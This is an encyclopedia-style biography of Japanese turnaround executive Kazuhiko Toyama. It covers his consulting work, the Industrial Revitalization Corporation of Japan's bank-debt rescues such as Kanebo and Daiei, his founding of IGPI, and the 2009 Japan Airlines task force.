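# Kazuhiko Toyama: consultant, company rescuer and founder of Industrial Growth Platform

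## Law, consulting and Japan's bad-loan crisis, 1985 to 2003

Kazuhiko Toyama (born 1960) is a Japanese business executive best known for rescuing indebted companies. He was chief operating officer of the Industrial Revitalization Corporation of Japan (IRCJ), a state-backed rescue fund that operated from 2003 to 2007, and then founded the advisory and investment firm Industrial Growth Platform, Inc. (IGPI). In June 2026 he chaired Japan Platform of Industrial Transformation (JPiX), the IGPI group's long-term investment company, and the Japan Association of Corporate Directors, according to Yamada's (2026) article on the carmaker Honda, *冨山和彦氏｢ホンダ三部社長は…｣*.

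### From law to consulting

Toyama passed the national bar examination in 1984 and took his law degree at the University of Tokyo in 1985, according to *登壇者ご紹介*, a speaker profile from JTTRI, a transport research institute. He joined Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American strategy consultancy, the year he graduated instead of practising law. In a conversation that IGPI Group published decades later, he still recalled a book from his student days that measured the maturity of a country's capitalism by the maturity of its bankruptcy law.

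In 1986 Toyama and nine other consultants left BCG to set up Corporate Directions, Inc. (CDI). *Corporate Rehab*, a profile in the magazine *The Canadian*, says he launched the firm himself, but he had worked for less than two years and is very unlikely to have been the senior figure among the ten.

It is harder to establish why they left. CDI later marketed itself as working differently from foreign consultancies. MyVision's *JOB LISTINGS*, a recruitment agency's description, contrasts foreign consultancies that worked mainly through top executives with CDI, which also involved middle managers because much of the initiative in Japanese companies comes from them. The trade directory entry *Corporate Directions* presents CDI as a firm of Asian origin that fits its advice to local culture. Both are promotional texts from long after the event. They are consistent with the ten wanting to do consulting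 differently from an American firm, but also with their simply wanting their own business.

At CDI, Toyama drew up strategies for companies in a range of industries and helped to carry them out, according to the biographical note to NIRA's *産業再生機構の経験から*, a March 2006 interview by a Tokyo policy institute. He completed an MBA and a course in public management at Stanford University in 1992, and became CDI's president in 2001. Before the state hired him to rescue companies, he had already worked on some that had failed or were close to it. The note names Japan Leasing, a large leasing company, and Akiyama, a mid-sized maker of printing presses. It does not specify his role, which could have ranged from writing a rescue plan to running the company. JAGAT's *会社は頭から腐り、現場から再生する* (2012), from the printing industry's technical association, also credits him with work on rebuilding both companies.

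UC San Diego's *Kazuhiko Toyama*, a profile for a two-week residency in March 2010, describes CDI as a firm that "successfully turned around 41 companies in Japan", but it most likely credits CDI with the IRCJ's total. Toyama (2006), in *産業再生機構の経験*, a set of slides on the fund's work, listed the IRCJ's 41 cases by name, from a department store in August 2003 to a group of hot-spring hotels in February 2005. Watanabe and Takeda (2021), in *2000年代の産業再生政策*, a history of the government's rescue policy, give the same total. Two other profiles, JST's *Mr. Kazuhiko Toyama* and one from CCCJ, describe him as a founding member and later chief executive of CDI but give no such figure for the firm.

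### Land, main banks and loans that stayed on the books

The bad-loan problem that led Toyama to leave consulting had been building for more than a decade. Japanese banks lent against property that companies pledged as security, so they had little need to ask whether the business itself earned enough to repay. In the NIRA interview, Toyama said that hardly any financial institution had ever properly assessed a borrower's earning power and acted on that assessment.

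A company's main bank, the one that lent it the most, was responsible for supervising it and bearing the largest loss if it failed. The bank often held shares in the company, and together with its allied companies might own around 30 percent. Other lenders took the main bank's presence as a sign that their loans were safe. Toyama thought the arrangement had worked well until about the early 1970s, while capital was scarce. Once money became plentiful, the banks lost influence over borrowers, and neither shareholders nor officials took over the supervision.

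Then the bubble of the late 1980s burst and land prices collapsed. The security no longer covered the loans, and many borrowers earned too little to repay them. A loan is non-performing when the borrower is no longer repaying it as agreed. For the company, the same sum is debt it can never repay. Toyama's slides show the two as matching blocks on a pair of balance sheets.

Banks coped by leaving the land on their books at its old value. Marking it down would have forced them to declare more bad loans, which many were too weak to absorb. Toyama said in the IGPI Group conversation that the banks knew the figures were a "fictitious narrative" but carried on. Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and the brokerage Yamaichi Securities failed in November 1997, and the state nationalised two more large banks at the end of 1998. By the count in Watanabe and Takeda, loans of doubtful soundness came to 135 trillion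 yen across all lenders in the early 2000s, close to 30 percent of Japan's annual output. That count used a broad definition, which included loans merely needing attention. Very low interest rates made the weakest of these loans cheap to keep going.

Officials disagreed about how far the banks were to blame. Norihiko Ishiguro, who ran the industrial structure division at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), thought the bad loans were a result of the long slump as well as a cause of it. On that view, forcing banks to write everything off quickly would close companies that had usable businesses and deepen the slump. From mid-2002 his slogan was that bad loans and excess company debt were two sides of one coin, which became an argument for repairing the borrowers at the same time as the banks.

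### Why everyone waited

Toyama recalled economists saying that a company unable to pay its debts should go through insolvency proceedings, but nobody with a say wanted that. Managers would lose their jobs and might face lawsuits, employees would face layoffs, shareholders' stock would become worthless, and banks would come under pressure to forgive debt. Toyama called the resulting inaction a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing course alone. He also compared it to people sitting motionless in a bath that is too hot.

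For example, a hypothetical company owes 50 billion yen to its main bank, 30 billion to bank B and 20 billion to bank C. Its future earnings are worth 60 billion yen today, so it cannot repay 40 billion of the 100 billion it owes.

One way to deal with the 40 is court-led insolvency, which can bind lenders who object. But it may also stop payments to suppliers, who then stop delivering, and the business loses value. If it loses a quarter of its value, the lenders have 45 to share instead of 60. An out-of-court workout, in which the company and its lenders agree to reduce the debt without a court, avoids that damage but traditionally needs every lender's consent. The simplest tool in a workout is the debt waiver, in which a lender gives up part of its claim. The difficulty is agreeing how much each lender should give up.

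| Lender | Claim | Waiver if all cut by the same percentage | Waiver if the main bank bears it all | Waiver if bank C can lose only 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main bank | 50 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Bank B | 30 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Bank C | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Debt left | 100 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

If every bank wrote off 40 percent of its loans to the borrower, the matter would be settled. But the main bank was customarily expected to pay, on the argument that it had failed to watch the borrower. Its executives could not justify losing 40 of the 50 it had lent to their own shareholders, so they delayed. The other banks might well suspect that the borrower was in trouble, but they had no reason to say so first.

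When talks did produce a deal, it tended to look like the one in the last column. A large borrower could have a hundred lenders, one or two of them so weak that a deep cut would make them fail. Because every lender had to agree, the cut could be no deeper than the weakest could survive. In the example, each lender gives up a tenth, and the company still owes 90 on a business worth 60. Toyama called this the typical failure in his slides. The old managers stay because that makes agreement easier, and the company gets no new people, money or strategy. Earnings fall further, and the company asks for more relief or goes bankrupt. Toyama was presenting the IRCJ as the cure and had reason to make the alternative look bad, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

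A debt-for-equity swap, in which a lender gives up a claim and receives shares in the company, makes the loss easier to accept. Suppose the three banks exchange the excess 40 for all of the company's shares. Debt falls to 60, as it would after a waiver, and the shares are worth nothing at first. If the business recovers to 75, the banks get the extra 15, which would have gone to the existing shareholders after a waiver.

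Interest in the swap grew in the spring of 1999. Takashi Imai, chairman of the business federation Keidanren, reportedly pressed it on the finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa. According to Watanabe and Takeda, bankers feared that their own shareholders would sue if they forgave the debts of a company that had not legally failed, and a swap appealed to them because it at least gave them something in return.

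Tax was another obstacle, because forgiven debt counts as income. A waiver of 100 billion yen could bring a tax bill of about 30 billion. In the example, a company with no spare cash would owe 12 in tax on a waiver of 40. Under a court-approved plan, the company could deduct losses on its revalued assets from that income. Companies had no assurance of the same treatment in out-of-court deals until April 2003, when the tax agency accepted it for certain government-certified plans.

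### An office in search of outsiders

By 2002 the state had a buyer for bad loans, the Resolution and Collection Corporation, whose main business was collecting from borrowers. Banks hesitated to sell to it because it generally paid market price, around a tenth of a loan's book value. Imai, by then Keidanren's honorary chairman, objected that a faster clean-up on these terms would only destroy companies. On 22 October he proposed a body for industrial rescue to the chief cabinet secretary. The finance ministry had reportedly been working on a similar plan in private since August. The government announced the body that became the IRCJ on 30 October and opened an office to prepare it on 8 November.

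Keita Nishiyama, an official from METI, joined that office. A few years earlier, Nishiyama had toured Germany, France, Britain and the United States to ask judges, lawyers and managers how insolvency worked. In France, the commercial court judges were business people serving fixed terms. Nishiyama concluded that copying foreign statutes would not help Japan without people who knew how to use them. In the IGPI Group conversation, Nishiyama says the first meeting with Toyama was in 2002, during the work at the office, which means it was in November or December.

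Toyama told The Canadian that the officials "went looking for somebody to lead it" and wanted him because few people had a background in several of the relevant fields. He had passed the bar, spent most of two decades in consulting and worked on failed companies. They made him chief operating officer, with Atsushi Saito as president.

In the 1990s, public bodies had taken over bad loans from the banks and then just held them. In an interview for Watanabe and Takeda, Nishiyama wanted to avoid a repeat in which the loans moved to the new body together with the bank staff who had handled them, and everyone waited for the economy to improve. A banker seconded from a bank would also be judging that bank's claims. Nishiyama therefore wanted independent professionals, and a fixed closing date so that nobody could wait.

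Besides independence, Toyama wanted the IRCJ to have first-rate staff who could easily earn a living elsewhere and had no ties to a sponsor. He argued that it needed such people because those who wanted to preserve the old system were experts. He has called this staffing requirement an absolute condition of his side's participation, and credits Sadakazu Tanigaki, the minister in charge, with accepting it.

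Toyama was plainly one of those who insisted that the IRCJ take no staff from banks, but other participants also had a part in the rule. The banks had asked to send staff to handle their own cases. Ryuichi Yamashita, another METI official in the office, recalled that the officials were against this but that the core group of incoming professionals would not accept it on any terms, which supports Toyama's account. Saito wrote that he found many bank employees in the office during the preparations, felt at once that this was wrong and sent them back. On 11 April 2003 the government made it policy that the IRCJ would not hire from banks.

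The IRCJ was established five days later. It could not force banks to hand over loans, so its first cases would depend on the cooperation of the banks whose staff it had just turned away.

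## Rescuing indebted companies at the Industrial Revitalization Corporation, 2003 to 2007

The IRCJ opened on 8 May 2003, and at first almost no bank brought it a company. Watanabe and Takeda explain that the banks had wanted a different kind of fund and disliked the IRCJ's refusal to take their staff. The first three rescues, on 28 August, were of a department store in Fukushima, a builder of flats in Tokyo, and Kyushu Sangyo Kotsu, a bus and haulage group in Kumamoto. Saito later recalled that people dismissed them as small.

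### Who decided what

Saito was president. A seven-member committee, chaired by Shinjiro Takagi, decided which companies to support, which claims to buy and when to sell them. Takagi had led the drafting of Japan's guidelines for out-of-court workouts. Toyama, as senior managing director and chief operating officer, ran the staff who examined the companies, worked out the plans and negotiated with the banks. The staff had grown to about 150 people by September 2004. Toyama had no formal vote on any rescue, since his slides of February 2006 list Saito as a committee member but not himself. He influenced the rescues through the cases his staff prepared and their later work at the companies.

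The IRCJ borrowed by auction for six months at a time, and the state guaranteed up to 10 trillion yen of this borrowing. The IRCJ's own capital was about 50.5 billion yen. When the guarantee limit was set in late 2002, the major banks held about 12 trillion yen of the loans officials had in mind, and the IRCJ was meant to buy only those not held by main banks. The limit turned out to be generous, since the claims in all the IRCJ's cases had a face value of about 4 trillion yen, according to Toyama's slides.

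The first design allowed the fund only to buy and resell claims. METI officials pressed for the fund to have the power to lend and buy shares as well. Toyama wanted this too. He recalled in the IGPI Group conversation that others resisted it as a form of nationalisation. He thought a loan the fund merely bought and held would soon go bad again.

### A rescue, step by step

Toyama (2004), *産業再生機構が果たしている役割と機構後に向けた課題*, a paper for a symposium on company rescue, describes how the IRCJ decided which companies to support. A company and its main bank first consulted the IRCJ, whose staff usually worked with them on a plan for three months or more. The company and the bank then applied jointly for support. The IRCJ's committee agreed only if it thought the core business could recover and the plan met set standards for debt and productivity.

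Next the IRCJ approached the other lenders, who could either sell it their claims or keep them and consent to the plan. This took a month or two. Once the committee had approved the purchases, the IRCJ could put in money, recruit managers from outside and station its own people at the company. The IRCJ had to try to sell its claims and shares within three years. Throughout, the company kept paying its suppliers in full, so only the lenders bore losses.

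In the earlier example, a company owes 100 billion yen on a business worth 60 billion, so an equal cut is 40 percent. Banks B and C sell their claims of 30 billion and 20 billion to the IRCJ for 18 billion and 12 billion. That leaves two lenders, the IRCJ and the remaining bank, each with a claim of 50 billion. Each gives up 20 billion, so the company now owes 60 billion. The IRCJ has paid 30 billion for claims now worth 30 billion, so it makes money only if the business improves and it owns some of the shares.

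The IRCJ paid a higher price in a real case that went much the same way. It bought claims on Taiho Kogyo, a maker of industrial chemicals, for 4,057 million yen, or 95 percent of their face value of 4,271 million, according to an IRCJ (2006) notice. It exchanged 850 million of the debt for shares, and by January 2006 Taiho had repaid the other 3,421 million. Leaving interest aside, the IRCJ still had to earn 636 million yen from the shares to recover what it had paid.

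The electronics retailer Matsuya Denki needed a mixture of methods. It had a history of legal trouble, including suspected insider trading, so a buyer would want a court procedure to cut off claims that might surface later. But such a procedure could also have stopped payments to suppliers. In the Cabinet Office's (2004) transcript of the symposium, Toyama credits the judge, the court's supervisor and the company's lawyers with agreeing to pay suppliers effectively in full, which kept the business almost intact.

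### Why an outsider could end the waiting

Toyama told NIRA that a third party with a public character had to step in to break the Nash equilibrium among the lenders. The IRCJ had no old loans to protect, so it could propose an equal cut without seeming to push the loss onto someone else. An equal cut was also easier for a main bank's executives to defend to their shareholders than a voluntary sacrifice.

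Hideaki Sudo, a lawyer who had advised on about ten workouts under the guidelines, told the symposium about a case without such a body. The main bank of a marine construction company in Kobe had sent it no directors and saw no reason to take more than its share. It proposed an equal cut, some lenders refused, and the company went to court the same day. Sudo said that once the IRCJ was involved, lenders resigned themselves to equal cuts. Yoichiro Yokoyama of the state-owned Development Bank of Japan added that the IRCJ's founding law called for government lenders to cooperate in waivers, which they had been slow to do.

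But a weak bank still took a loss when it sold a loan to the IRCJ. Bank C gets 12 billion yen for a loan of 20 billion, and can afford this only if it has already set aside money for the other 8 billion. From late 2002 the government was forcing the major banks to set aside this money, through stricter inspections and a target of halving their bad-loan ratio by March 2005. This made delay more expensive for the banks just as the IRCJ opened. Having an outsider involved made agreement easier, but would not have been enough if delay had stayed cheap.

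### Land or earnings

The lenders also had to agree on what the company was worth. The IRCJ used discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash a business is expected to produce and counts later cash for less. Suppose the example company will produce 4.8 billion yen a year indefinitely, and the discount rate is 8 percent. Next year's cash is worth 4.8/1.08, or 4.4 billion yen today, and the cash due in ten years is worth 2.2 billion. All the future cash together is worth 4.8/0.08, or 60 billion. The company has also pledged land that the banks carry on their books at 90 billion yen but that would sell for 35 billion.

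| Basis for the value | Value (billion yen) | Waiver on a debt of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Land at its old book value | 90 | 10 |
| Discounted cash flow | 60 | 40 |
| Land at today's price | 35 | 65 |

Banks that had expected the price in the first row accused the IRCJ of behaving like a vulture fund. Toyama said that 95 of every hundred questions they asked about a business plan were about the collateral, and hardly any were about whether the plan would work. But Keiichi Ando of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation told the symposium that bad-loan funds had offered little more than the land was worth, as in the last row, and that the IRCJ's prices were closer to the banks' own estimates.

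The valuation also determined how much of the loss the state bore. If the IRCJ had bought every claim at 90 percent of face value, the state would have absorbed 30 billion yen of the banks' loss. Toyama recalled that some people expected it to do this as a quiet way of giving the banks public money. Discounted cash flow valuations were also open to argument. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the same company would be worth 80 billion yen and the waiver would fall to 20 billion.

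Toyama's 2004 paper gives the debts and the relief, including debt-for-equity swaps, in actual cases:

| Company | Borrowings (billion yen) | Relief (billion yen) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyushu Sangyo Kotsu | 53.6 | 26.4 | 49% |
| Mitsui Mining | 242.5 | 162.5 | 67% |
| Kanebo | 601.4 | 99.5 | 17% |

At Mitsui Mining, an energy and building-materials group, the banks and the IRCJ disagreed widely about the value of the land. Robert Feldman, an economist at Morgan Stanley, said they settled the disagreement by bringing in specialist valuers.

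### Kanebo

Kanebo, which made textiles, cosmetics, medicines and food, was the IRCJ's best-known case. Cosmetics was the valuable part and employed 8,714 of the group's 13,580 workers. The IRCJ separated it into its own company and agreed to support it in March 2004. The rest of the group received relief on a small share of its debt, presumably because Kanebo had such a good business to sell.

The main source for what happened inside the cosmetics company is Toyama's interview with NIRA. Customers were moving from specialist shops to drugstores, and Kanebo was slow to follow because its sales system depended on the shops. The IRCJ reorganised the sales force and revised the rebates paid to retailers. Toyama said he happened to know the industry well, but that the company's younger managers had already reached the same conclusions. Unlike those at the top, people of about 40 had to think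 about the next ten or twenty years. The new president was 41, and the appointment removed several layers of decision-making.

Toyama did not change how the roughly 7,000 beauty advisers worked. They sold expensive products face to face, on fixed salaries, and by his account outsold everyone else in the industry. A business adviser trained in American management might have put them on commission. Toyama thought this would be a mistake, because they worked in teams and cared most about not letting their colleagues down. They stayed even though they knew that foreign brands, whose staff worked at the next counter, paid more.

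The IRCJ then had to sell the cosmetics company, which had few assets besides its people. Toyama made the company's decisions and its dealings with retailers easy for a buyer to follow, and left larger choices, such as alliances, to the new owner. The household-goods maker Kao bought the company. Toyama's slides list Kao and Trinity Investment, a vehicle for investment funds, as the sponsors for the rest of Kanebo.

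Kanebo had also falsified its accounts on a huge scale. In *事業再編・再生と労使関係*, an essay for a trade-union research institute, Toyama (2016) traced the fraud to the failure of Kanebo's managers to get out of textiles in time. In his account, they put the survival of the company as a community ahead of the individual businesses, and hid the losses that followed. Business leaders told him at the time that Kanebo was a special case, but he thought the later scandals at Olympus and Toshiba had proved them wrong.

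In the same essay, Toyama wrote that managers at Kanebo, Mitsui Mining and Daiei, and at Japan Airlines, whose rescue he later helped to plan, told him the unions would never accept a sale or a cut, but that he often found the unions among the most cooperative people he dealt with. He argued that union officials faced questions of jobs and competition every day, while managers used the unions as an excuse to avoid unwelcome decisions. He was writing for union readers, and the employees who lost their jobs might have described it differently. In 2006 he had already claimed, calling it half a boast, that there had been hardly any union disputes at the IRCJ's companies.

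### Daiei, the harder case

The IRCJ agreed to support the supermarket chain Daiei on 28 December 2004, three months before its power to buy loans ran out. Many capable people had left Daiei because of years of uncertainty about its debts, and Toyama conceded that an earlier rescue would have been easier. Retailers earned a gross margin of about 20 percent, compared with about 70 percent for Kanebo's cosmetics, so Daiei had less to spend on changing how it sold its goods. Its main advantage was its store sites, which a competitor would struggle to replace, and Toyama thought the rescue depended on earning more from them. The investment fund Advantage Partners and the trading house Marubeni became Daiei's sponsors.

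### The result

The IRCJ made the last decision to sell in its 41 cases on 2 March 2007 and dissolved itself on 15 March, a year ahead of schedule, according to its press release (2007). According to its liquidation notice of 5 June 2007, it had 94.0 billion yen left, of which 50.7 billion went to its shareholders and 43.3 billion to the treasury. The shareholders got back less than half a percent more than they had put in, so the surplus over capital was about 43.5 billion yen. The IRCJ had also paid 31.2 billion yen in taxes during its life.

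At the closing press conference, Saito recalled early predictions that taxpayers would end up paying. The Japan Times' *IRCJ disbands, lauds role in fostering rehab leaders* (2007) reports that Toyama credited employees at the rescued companies and the professionals who had joined the fund. The surplus shows that the fund itself cost taxpayers nothing, but it excludes what the banks gave up and the public capital that some of them had received.

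### Crowding out, easy cases and good timing

Some critics said that the IRCJ took business from private funds. Toyama replied in 2004 that there was little to take, because Japan's market in bad loans was really a market in the land that secured them, which a buyer could sell one property at a time. Buying a whole company out of court required the agreement of all its banks, so almost all the large rescues by private funds had gone through the courts. The IRCJ also sold several of its companies to private funds. It therefore seems to have taken only limited business from them, although, unlike any private rival, it could borrow with a state guarantee.

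Naoki Tanaka, an economic commentator, objected to the guarantee itself. He told the symposium that if the law made workouts too difficult, parliament should change the law. He thought people had accepted the IRCJ only because its closing date was already set. Toyama agreed that better laws would make the IRCJ unnecessary, and called it a bridge to them. Yokoyama had a more practical worry, that the IRCJ could be both lender and owner at once. Lenders want safety and owners gain from risk, so they normally keep each other in check.

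Toyama's own slides give some support to the charge that the IRCJ chose easy cases. At most half of the companies that made enquiries reached a detailed examination, and at most 40 percent of those won support, so the 41 rescues imply more than 200 enquiries. Some companies found a private solution or disliked the IRCJ's terms, and it judged others beyond saving. Takagi had spoken of about a hundred cases, but Yokoyama thought the lower number reasonable for the size of the staff, given how much work each company took. In *Activity of IRCJ and Banking Crisis in Japan*, Okina (2009), who had sat on the committee that chose the 41 companies, puts their combined borrowings at just over a tenth of all bad debts at the time. Kanebo and Daiei were not easy cases, but the surplus is weak evidence of how the fund would have done with the companies it turned away.

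The economic recovery is harder to discount. Nobuo Matsuki, who ran a private investment fund, told the symposium that buyers of whole companies do best when they buy after a long decline, and that Japan had reached that point. The IRCJ bought until March 2005 and had sold everything two years later. In 2006 Toyama listed strong demand from China and elsewhere among the reasons Japan seemed to be out of trouble.

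He returned to the question in Toyama (2024), *ヒアリング資料*, slides for a government committee reviewing JOIN, a public-private fund for transport and urban projects abroad. He argued that detailed investment rules and close monitoring by officials achieve little, and that 90 percent of success depends on who does the work and with what incentives. He thought such funds should pay what private investment firms pay and dismiss people who fail. He also thought a permanent body could not repeat the success of the IRCJ, which could operate for at most five years.

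This explanation is plausible, but in it Toyama gives himself part of the credit. He has also said that the IRCJ was the only public-private fund of its time to follow these principles, so there is no second case to test them on. According to the same slides, successful investors are lucky as well as skilled, and no amount of later work can save a bad company bought at a high price. By that reasoning, part of the IRCJ's surplus came from buying near the bottom of the market.

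## Founding Industrial Growth Platform and planning a rescue of Japan Airlines

Toyama founded IGPI with others from the IRCJ in 2007, the year the fund closed. In the IGPI Group conversation, he explains that the IRCJ's rescues had left two problems unsolved. One was a shortage of capable managers, which he had seen in companies of every size and industry. Many Japanese managers had done well by following a playbook while the population was growing and there were Western companies to catch up with, but far fewer could decide for themselves where a company should go.

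The other problem was that the IRCJ had only about two years, which was enough to restore a company's profits by cutting obvious excess. Adapting the business to a changed market came afterwards and required new investment, new people and an owner who could wait for the return.

Takashi Muraoka describes the founders' diagnosis a little differently in *CEO就任ご挨拶*, his message on becoming IGPI's chief executive in 2020. He says they thought Japan had ample money, technology and methods for planning strategy but lacked management. Both accounts can be right if money was plentiful but few investors were willing to leave it in a company for long.

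IGPI earns its income by advising clients and by buying and running companies. Its staff often go into a client company to carry out the advice alongside the managers. When IGPI owns a company, it bears the results of its own decisions. By 2020 its work ranged from strategy for global companies to helping the owners of old family firms with their wills. It had a little over 200 staff of its own and more than 5,000 in the whole group.

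Toyama did not want the firm to become a "Toyama & Co.", so he set it up as a partnership, like a law firm, with equal shares for everyone. His main reason was succession. If a founder keeps 60 percent of a firm whose value grows from 1 billion yen to 10 billion, the successors need 6 billion yen to buy the founder out. They could raise it by listing the firm on the stock market, but Toyama thought a listing would disturb the way IGPI was meant to grow. If 17 partners own the same firm equally, each holding is worth only about 0.6 billion yen.

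In 2020, when IGPI had 17 partners, Toyama, then about 60, handed the chief executive's post to Muraoka, a close colleague who had overseen the Daiei and Mitsui Mining cases at the IRCJ. Muraoka told readers they were wrong if they had assumed that Toyama owned IGPI and would run it for life. Toyama went on to chair the wider group, so the arrangement has survived a change of chief executive but has not yet been tested by his departure.

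### Five weeks at Japan Airlines

The financial crisis of 2008 began soon after IGPI opened and brought it a lot of rescue work. Toyama's best-known assignment of the period, planning a rescue of Japan Airlines (JAL), came from a government minister. JAL had raised 140 billion yen from the public in 2007, issued another 150 billion yen of shares in 2008 and borrowed 100 billion yen with a state guarantee in June 2009. It still lost 99 billion yen between April and June of that year.

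At the end of August the Democratic Party of Japan won the election in a landslide. The new transport minister, Seiji Maehara, abolished the previous government's panel on the airline. He called JAL's proposal to cut 6,800 jobs and 50 routes far from satisfactory, according to The Japan Times' *Another JAL rehab task force launched* (2009).

On 25 September Maehara appointed five advisers, the JAL Revitalization Task Force, who reported directly to him. Maehara's notice (2009), *「JAL再生タスクフォース」の設置について*, names Takagi, who had chaired the IRCJ's committee, as leader and Toyama as deputy leader. Toyama was also one of four members in charge of the work itself. Two of the others, Tomoo Tasaku of PwC Advisory and Shoichiro Onishi of Frontier Management, had also held posts at the IRCJ. The fifth adviser was Soichiro Oku of Raison Capital Partners.

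Formally, the plan was still JAL's. The airline was to choose outside experts acceptable to the task force, and they would draw up the plan with JAL's staff under its direction. The Japan Times expected 20 to 30 experts. All five advisers had posts at firms in finance, investment or business advice. The notice contained no rule on who would pay the experts or whether they could come from the advisers' firms. This left room for a conflict of interest, though it does not show that anyone profited.

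By mid-October the task force was proposing that lenders waive 250 billion yen of JAL's debt and swap another 50 billion for shares, according to Nikkei's *JAL Turnaround Task Force Seeks Y300bn In Debt Relief* (2009). The task force estimated that JAL owed at least 250 billion yen more than its assets were worth. On that estimate, the relief would raise JAL's net assets to 50 billion yen, and a capital increase of 150 billion would raise them to 200 billion. Further losses would quickly reduce that figure, since the task force expected an operating loss of more than 190 billion yen that year without drastic action.

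The task force also wanted to cut the pension scheme's shortfall from about 330 billion yen to 100 billion by halving payments to current staff and retirees. At least two-thirds of the retirees would have to agree. An outsider would replace the president, Haruka Nishimatsu, and the airline would fly smaller planes and concentrate on routes popular with business travellers. Early reports put the job cuts at more than 9,000. By late October the figure had risen to 13,000, to be cut by March 2015, which would leave a workforce of about 35,000, according to CAPA's *Japan Government-backed body to oversee JAL turnaround* (2009), a digest of press reports.

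### Why the banks refused

JAL's largest lender was the state-owned Development Bank of Japan, which was owed 230 billion yen in March 2009. Three big commercial banks had lent a combined 147 billion, according to International Business Times' *JAL to seek $2.8 billion debt waiver, capital boost*. The lenders were unconvinced by the request for 300 billion yen of relief, and the Development Bank strongly opposed it. The task force reduced the request to 250 billion, but the lenders rejected that too.

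According to Reuters' *JAL cuts debt relief request, banks reject*, the lenders rejected the reduced request because they thought their share of the burden was still too large and nobody had told them how much public money the state would put in. Nikkei's *Without Creditor Support, Latest JAL Rehab Plans Will Not Fly* (2009) explains that they also disliked the idea of a workout because it would protect shareholders and bondholders at the banks' expense. Even if the big lenders agreed, smaller ones might not.

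At the IRCJ, Toyama had negotiated for a fund that could buy out a reluctant lender, but the task force had no such fund. It could warn the banks that JAL might go bankrupt, and Nikkei reported that it planned to do so. But Takagi believed that bankruptcy would badly damage the airline's reputation, so the warning can't have been very convincing.

Press reports disagree on the sums, mainly because they mix up waivers, swaps and new capital. For example, World Airline News' *JAL's task force submits restructuring plan* describes 150 billion yen as swaps, but Nikkei's more detailed breakdown lists it as the capital increase. The Japan Times' *JAL to seek revival under state* (2009) describes the final 250 billion yen of relief as waivers alone.

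| Report | Relief from lenders (billion yen) | New capital (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | 300 (250 waivers, 50 swaps) | 150 |
| World Airline News | 300, all waivers | 150, called swaps |
| International Business Times | 250, waivers and swaps | 150 |
| Reuters | 250, waivers and swaps | not given |
| CAPA | 250, waivers or swaps | 300 |
| The Japan Times | 250, all waivers | up to 300 |

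The final 250 billion yen most likely covered waivers and swaps together. If so, the request to lenders fell by 50 billion yen during October while the new capital doubled. Takagi said public money would be necessary.

ETIC, a state body that could supply the money, began work in October and could raise up to 1.6 trillion yen with a government guarantee. On 29 October the task force gave Maehara its final report, and JAL announced that it was consulting ETIC. The next day a new team of officials from several ministries met under Maehara to oversee the airline, according to CAPA's *Minister to head Government team formed to oversee JAL restructure* (2009).

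The task force was due to settle the plan by the end of November. It most likely finished a month early because the lenders would not act without public money, which ETIC could offer but the task force could not. Maehara declined to publish the details of the task force's plan, saying that with ETIC now in charge, publication would be meaningless and might make ETIC's job harder.

### The rescue that others carried out

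ETIC reassessed JAL and in late December proposed to the banks that the airline go to court, according to CAPA's *JAL bankruptcy proposed as option* (2009). JAL filed for bankruptcy protection on 19 January 2010. With liabilities of 2.32 trillion yen, the bankruptcy was the largest failure of a non-financial company in postwar Japan, according to The Japan Times Weekly (2010). The Development Bank and the three big commercial banks joined JAL in applying for ETIC's support. Kazuo Inamori, the founder of the electronics company Kyocera, became JAL's chairman on 1 February and took no pay.

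The transport ministry's summary of the rescue, *日本航空の再建について*, gives the terms, which were much harsher than those of October:

| | Task force's proposals | Court-led rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from creditors | 250 billion yen | 521.5 billion yen |
| New capital | up to 300 billion yen | 350 billion yen, from ETIC |
| Workforce | about 48,000 to 35,000 by March 2015 | about 48,000 to 32,000, mostly by March 2011 |

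Creditors gave up 87.5 percent of the claims subject to the cut, and shareholders lost everything. A court procedure can spread the loss to creditors such as bondholders, whom a workout would have spared, so the banks did not necessarily double their own losses by refusing the task force.

Hideo Seto, who chaired ETIC's decision-making committee, explained to a ministry panel in February 2013 why JAL went through a court procedure. A workout could reduce only JAL's debts to financial institutions, while court-appointed trustees could also cancel the shares, merge subsidiaries, end contracts and shut out claims that might surface later. According to the panel's minutes, *第2回公的支援に関する競争政策検討小委員会議事録* (2013), Seto also thought the filing would help change attitudes inside the company. Even after the filing, Inamori complained that employees had little sense that JAL had failed.

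Takagi had feared that suppliers and passengers would desert a bankrupt airline, and ETIC prepared for that danger. Seto's slides for the panel (2013), *日本航空の再生支援における会社更生手続の活用と公平な競争*, describe a credit line of 600 billion yen from ETIC and the Development Bank, of which JAL drew 305 billion. ETIC also required JAL to honour its trade debts, leases, tickets and air miles. Takagi's fear may have been sound for an ordinary bankruptcy, but in this one the state could afford to protect suppliers and passengers.

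JAL earned an operating profit of 204.9 billion yen in the year to March 2012, compared with 75.7 billion in the court-approved plan. It returned to the stock market that September, and ETIC sold the shares it had bought for 350 billion yen for 663.3 billion. An executive of JAL's competitor All Nippon Airways, named Shimizu in the minutes, told the panel that court protection and public money had together raised JAL's annual net profit by about 100 billion yen. The ministry's estimate was about 86 billion. Seto credited JAL's employees for the speed of the recovery.

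ETIC, the trustees, Inamori and JAL's staff carried out this rescue, not Toyama. His documented part ended with the October report. Seto's chronology, which runs from the first consultation with ETIC to the relisting, includes no role for him or IGPI.

That report can be seen as simply a failed plan. The task force asked creditors for less than half of what they eventually gave up, and could not get even that. It also favoured a workout for a company whose problems went well beyond its bank loans.

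A kinder reading is that the court plan relied on the task force's diagnosis. That plan also replaced large aircraft with smaller ones, dropped loss-making routes, cut pensions and put an outsider at the top. Seto said that various experts had broadly agreed on the direction before ETIC arrived and that the difficulty was carrying it out, but did not single out the task force. JAL's own September plan had already included large cuts to jobs and routes.

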